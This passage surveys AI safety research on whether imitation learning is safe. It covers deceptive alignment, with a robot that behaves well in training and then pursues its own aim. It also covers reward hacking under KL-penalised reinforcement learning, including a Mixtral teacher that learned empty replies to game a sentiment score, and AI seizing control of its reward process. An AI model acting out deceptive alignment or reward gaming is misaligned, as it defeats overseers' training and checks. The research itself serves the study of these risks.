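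Much of the improvement may come from being able to go back to an earlier version. In a smaller comparison, Guo and colleagues gave every method the same number of attempts to improve the program. The average score was 7.7 without the option to go back, 13.9 when the models' own tests were used to decide whether to keep the old version, and 15.4 when the hidden games were used instead. This suggests that self-written tests help somewhat in deciding when to undo a change, even though a high score on them is weak evidence that a program is good.

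Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any method of self-assessment. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a learner rejects a harmless change and $\beta$ the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha+\beta\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)$$

where $P_+$ and $P_-$ describe everything the learner can observe after a harmless and after a harmful change. TV, the total variation distance, measures how different these are, from 0 for identical to 1 for always distinguishable. If the distance is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, however carefully the learner examines its evidence. If the evidence looks the same in both cases, the learner can do no better than guess, as with the two doors in the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

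An outside check helps only if it supplies evidence the learner lacks, and it can also be wrong. In one long run, a check using hidden games passed a new Breakout program because its score on those games had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its real performance had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

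## Whether imitation is a safe stage for advanced AI

A learner that can't reliably judge its own work might still be safe if it only did what a person would do. This would be a large advantage for very capable AI, because nobody would have to write down a goal that stays harmless when a powerful system pursues it. The argument is strongest for a learner that only imitates, and much weaker when reinforcement learning follows, as it usually does for language models.

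### The case for a copycat

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in a situation and then does it. Such a system would plan to take over the world only if its user would do so in its place. The user can have help from other AI systems while demonstrating, so the copycat needn't be limited to what people can do alone. However, Christiano doesn't regard this as a guarantee, because of cases like the slow block-stacking robot.

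Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced learner trained to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had such control. A learner that did both would be imitating people very badly, and training pushes it towards accurate imitation.

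But history shows only that nobody has managed to take control, and some people might have done so if they had been able to. The argument therefore depends partly on the imitator having no abilities beyond those of people, which may not be true. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, points out that text on the internet probably includes lists of numbers followed by their prime factors. The writer of such a list can pick two primes and multiply them, but a model that has to predict the factors from the product must factorise it. Predicting text can therefore take more ability than writing it. Christiano agreed that a good enough predictor would become much smarter than a human. He added that we can infer little from this about systems far from that limit, which may do their most useful thinking by copying the steps of human reasoning.

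Making a predictor more capable doesn't by itself change what it does. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing a character less clever than she is. If she correctly guesses which mistakes the character would make, she makes those mistakes on stage. The objections to Cohen and Hutter's claim mostly describe how the extra ability could end up serving some other purpose.

### Planning before restraint

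People plan, so a learner that copies their decisions well will probably learn to plan too. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that the learner is unlikely to plan exactly as people do. For example, a person might look only a limited distance ahead, and the learner might infer a planning process with no such limit. Unlimited planning is probably simpler to describe, so a learner that favours simple explanations could well arrive at it. The learner would then pursue its goals far more thoroughly than any person, perhaps by gaining control over whatever might interfere.

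Neural networks can learn to look ahead without being programmed to. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line, they could read the best move two turns ahead from its internal activity with 92 per cent accuracy. In some positions, its choice of move depended on this information. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adds that other things the network has learned can override the look-ahead, so internal planning doesn't necessarily determine what a network does.

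Cohen and Hutter reply that the demonstrations rule out an unlimited planner, because no human has ever behaved like one. Suppose a human-like planner takes 20 more bits to describe than an unlimited one, and a Bayesian learner halves a model's starting weight for each extra bit. The learner then begins with odds of about a million to one in favour of the unlimited planner. But if each of the expert's actions is half as likely under that model as under the human-like one, the odds are even after 20 actions and about a million to one against the unlimited planner after 40.

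In some situations, the expert may happen to act exactly as an unlimited planner would. But the learner has to explain all the demonstrations, and Cohen and Hutter think it would be strangely cumbersome to explain them by supposing that the expert plans like a human in most situations and without limits in a few.

Krueger thought this kind of reply was strong but possibly not decisive, because a neural network doesn't learn like a Bayesian predictor. It may learn in bursts, first adopting planning as a general explanation and only later learning the limits and shortcuts of human planning. In between, it could go through a dangerous period of planning without human restraint.

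Cohen and Hutter expect an advanced learning algorithm to make any small change that would improve its predictions. This expectation applies to neural networks as well as ideal predictors, but it concerns the end result of training, not the stages before it. A learner that trains only on recordings does not act during training, so if it became an unrestrained planner partway through, it could do little harm unless someone deployed it too early. The danger is greater if the learner acts while it trains, as in DAgger, or if human restraint would show only in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

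### A part of the predictor with a goal

Making a good prediction involves choices, such as which evidence to examine next. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. The worry about imitation is that part of the predictor makes these choices in pursuit of accuracy. Most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and less interference, so this part might try to take control of computers and the people who could switch them off.

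Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think that its choices affect anything outside the computation. To choose between options, it needs a model of what each one leads to, and they compare two such models:

- In Model N, a choice affects only the rest of the computation, which ends when the prediction comes out.
- In Model M, the computation runs on a particular computer on Earth, and a choice can also affect the world around that computer.

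Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a program's steps don't disturb their surroundings. No earlier choice has had a visible effect outside the computer before the prediction came out. If Model N is simpler, the part should believe it. The part then has no reason to look for ways to affect the outside world, so it is unlikely to happen upon evidence for Model M.

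Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M needs an additional rule, which links every possible choice to the state of one particular computer. A system that predicts people must already know a lot about the Earth and its computers, but a description of the Earth includes only the choices that the part actually makes. To compare options, the part also has to work out what would follow from choices it doesn't make. If the rule took 30 bits to describe, Model M would start with about a billionth of Model N's weight. Both models predict the same experiences, so nothing the part observes would change that ratio.

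This reply depends heavily on an idealised predictor. It assumes that part of a neural network would weigh theories about its own situation by their simplicity, which a trained network may not do. It also assumes that this part's goal covers only the current prediction. If the goal included later predictions, the part would have a reason to model the effects of each one. A learner that keeps training on situations its own outputs have influenced would also have evidence of those effects.

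Yudkowsky later gave a shorter argument that a system able to simulate a person working towards a goal must contain the ability to work towards goals. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A predictor that simulates a factory manager may work out which emails would get computers built, but nobody receives those emails as long as they are only a step in a calculation. This reply doesn't assume an ideal predictor, but it wouldn't apply if something else in the network carried out the plan.

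### Imitating only while training lasts

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe a system that behaves well in training for the wrong reason. Suppose training produces a planner that has its own aim and knows training will change that aim if it performs badly. The planner then has a reason to perform well until training ends. The paper calls this "deceptive alignment".

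In one example, a robot makes five trips across a small grid. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can change the robot only after the first two trips. If it goes to B on the first trip, training gives it the aim of reaching A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two trips, training leaves its aim unchanged, and it can go to B on the other three.

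This requires the planner to have an aim that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, the numbers that determine a network's behaviour. The planner must also know roughly what training rewards and expect the threat of being changed to go away. An imitator that met these conditions would copy the expert faithfully in any test it took to be part of training, so more demonstrations and more testing might reveal nothing. Hubinger and colleagues claim that this could happen, not that it is likely.

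Cohen and Hutter object that the examples involve reinforcement learning and extend to imitation only by analogy. They also repeat the point about Model N, that a planner inside an imitator has never seen its outputs affect the world, so it needn't believe in a world that continues after the next change to its parameters. This argument again depends on which beliefs are simplest. The argument is less reassuring for language models, because their training text may describe how people train and use them.

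Cohen and Hutter's other reply is about neural networks. A network that imitates well must contain a component that predicts what the expert would do. During training, the deceptive planner's only useful function is to pass that prediction on, and a fixed rule that always passed it on would work just as well. Replacing the planner with this rule would free its parameters, which the network could use to improve its predictions. They therefore expect training to gradually remove the planner, however clever it is.

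Hubinger and colleagues expect nearly the opposite, because once the planner cooperates fully, its aim hardly affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the aim to change. Neither paper tests this experimentally. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their argument is inconclusive and depends on the network's design. For example, if the same parameters serve both the planner and the imitation, training can't simply remove them. They still expect the planner to fade in that case, just as a network's ability to recognise musicians would fade if it continued training only on pictures.

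### When reinforcement learning starts from an imitator

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitators, and they regard very capable reinforcement learners that plan far ahead as a serious extinction risk. Many language models combine the two methods, because designers start reinforcement learning from a model that has learned to imitate. To keep the new policy $\pi$ close to this imitator, $\pi_0$, they often subtract a penalty from the reward:

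$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets its strength. This divergence is infinite for any policy that does something $\pi_0$ never does, so if $\pi_0$ were the expert's own policy, the penalty would rule out everything the expert never does.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this protection can fail when $\pi_0$ is only an imitation of the expert. Suppose the expert never lies and the imitator lies in one answer out of 200. The usual measure, KL(expert, imitator), is only 0.005, so the imitator is excellent by that standard. A new policy that also lies once in 200 answers has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the expert.

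Their main result is about a Bayesian imitator, which considers every possible program that might describe the expert and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any model of the expert. Construct another that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and from then on predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The event hasn't happened yet, so both models fit the demonstrations equally well.
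3. The altered model needs only an addition to the program, which recognises the event and searches for rewarding actions. If the addition is $\Delta$ bits long, the altered model has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of its total weight. A policy that switches to this behaviour has a divergence of at most

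$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)\ \le\ \ln\frac{1}{2^{-\Delta}}=\Delta\ln 2$$

If the addition is 100 bits long, the divergence is at most 69 over the rest of the learner's life. Over a million further steps, this averages less than 0.0001 per step. The bound is the same even if the expert would never behave this way.

More demonstrations hardly help, because they rule out some simple events as triggers but leave others that have yet to occur. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous driving datasets.

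This is compatible with the reply to Krueger. A model in which the expert plans like a human until a special event is indeed cumbersome, and an imitator that acted on its own predictions would follow a 100-bit version of it with a probability of around $2^{-100}$, which is negligible for a system that only imitates. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for such possibilities and makes them common if they earn more reward.

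The result is worrying only if the actions that earn the most reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues consider this plausible for a very capable system, which might permanently secure the maximum reward by taking control of the process that issues rewards. Nobody can build an imitator that considers every program, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to existing models.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

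Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained the teacher's side by reinforcement learning, rewarding it according to another program's rating, from 0 to 1, of how positive each of the student's replies sounded. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original Mixtral at 10 or 20 per conversation.

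The teacher learned to send empty replies. If the student also replied with nothing, the rating program gave that reply a neutral score of 0.5, and the short exchanges left room for more rewards. With a cap of 20, the teacher ended up silent, and with a cap of 10 it was silent part of the time. Most of the divergence came from the first few replies. Once the conversation consisted of blank lines, the original Mixtral also assigned high probability to more blank lines, so further silence added very little divergence.

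A cap of 10 allows a behaviour that occurs in one conversation out of about 22,000 to occur in every conversation, because $\ln 22{,}000$ is about 10. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations behave like this even that often, so the trained policy was probably further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and chose the original teacher over the one with a cap of 10 in 84.7 per cent of cases, and over the one with a cap of 20 in 88.7 per cent.

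The experiment supports the idea that a policy can change completely with only a small penalty if the new behaviour is simple. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general, because silence would have been simple whatever the reward. The researchers discarded one of the four runs with a cap of 10 because the teacher in that run had not learned to earn much reward.

Cloned networks can instead be too certain in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in simulated robots, in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. In this kind of training, the learner is penalised for departing from the imitator's policy. For continuous actions, the main part of the penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the imitator's variance. If the average actions differ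 by 0.1, this comes to 0.5 when the imitator's standard deviation is 0.1, and to 5,000 when it is 0.001. The learner then has to stay close to the imitator's bad guesses, which makes learning slow and unstable.

Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows in situations further from the demonstrations, and the robots learned much better. But in Cohen and colleagues' proof, uncertainty in new situations also keeps the penalty small when the learner departs from the expert. Designers may therefore need one kind of imitator if the penalty is meant to prevent dangerous behaviour and another if it is meant to speed up learning.

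### Whether the penalty works in practice

Other experiments have mostly measured whether the penalty stops a learner from exploiting a flawed reward, without testing whether the imitator's uncertainty causes the exploitation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a language model trained on ratings from another model, and a stronger model assessed the results. The trained model exploited the ratings about as much at every penalty strength tested, from 0.001 to 0.1, as it did with no penalty.

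*GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that, in models learning to operate apps and websites, a small penalty kept the policy from narrowing to a few actions too early. The penalty also made scores on recorded steps a better predictor of whether the model would complete real tasks.

How well the penalty works may depend on how large the errors in the reward can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it can fail if extreme errors are common enough (a heavy-tailed distribution). Suppose one in a million of the imitator's answers gets an undeserved score of 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time raises its average reward by about 100, but its divergence from the imitator is only about 0.08. Kwa and colleagues examined learned reward models that did not seem to have such extreme errors, but they warn that future sources of reward might.

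*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that strengthening the penalty keeps the learner near the imitator's level of performance, while weakening it lets the learner exploit errors in the reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes penalising changes in the situations the learner reaches, as well as or instead of changes in its actions, because slightly different actions can lead to very different situations. Some developers have dropped the penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples.

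Cohen and colleagues would keep the penalty and change the imitator. They propose the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. As long as it keeps the true model of the expert, it never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{cautious}})\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_E)$$

so any cap on the divergence from the imitator also caps the divergence from the expert. No finite reward can then make up for the penalty on an action that the expert would never take.

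Sometimes no action fits within the cap, and the learner has to ask the expert. The method also rules out useful behaviour that no human would show, so it limits how far the learner can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal because they had no practical way to build such an imitator for a language model. A group of separately trained networks might approximate one, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.
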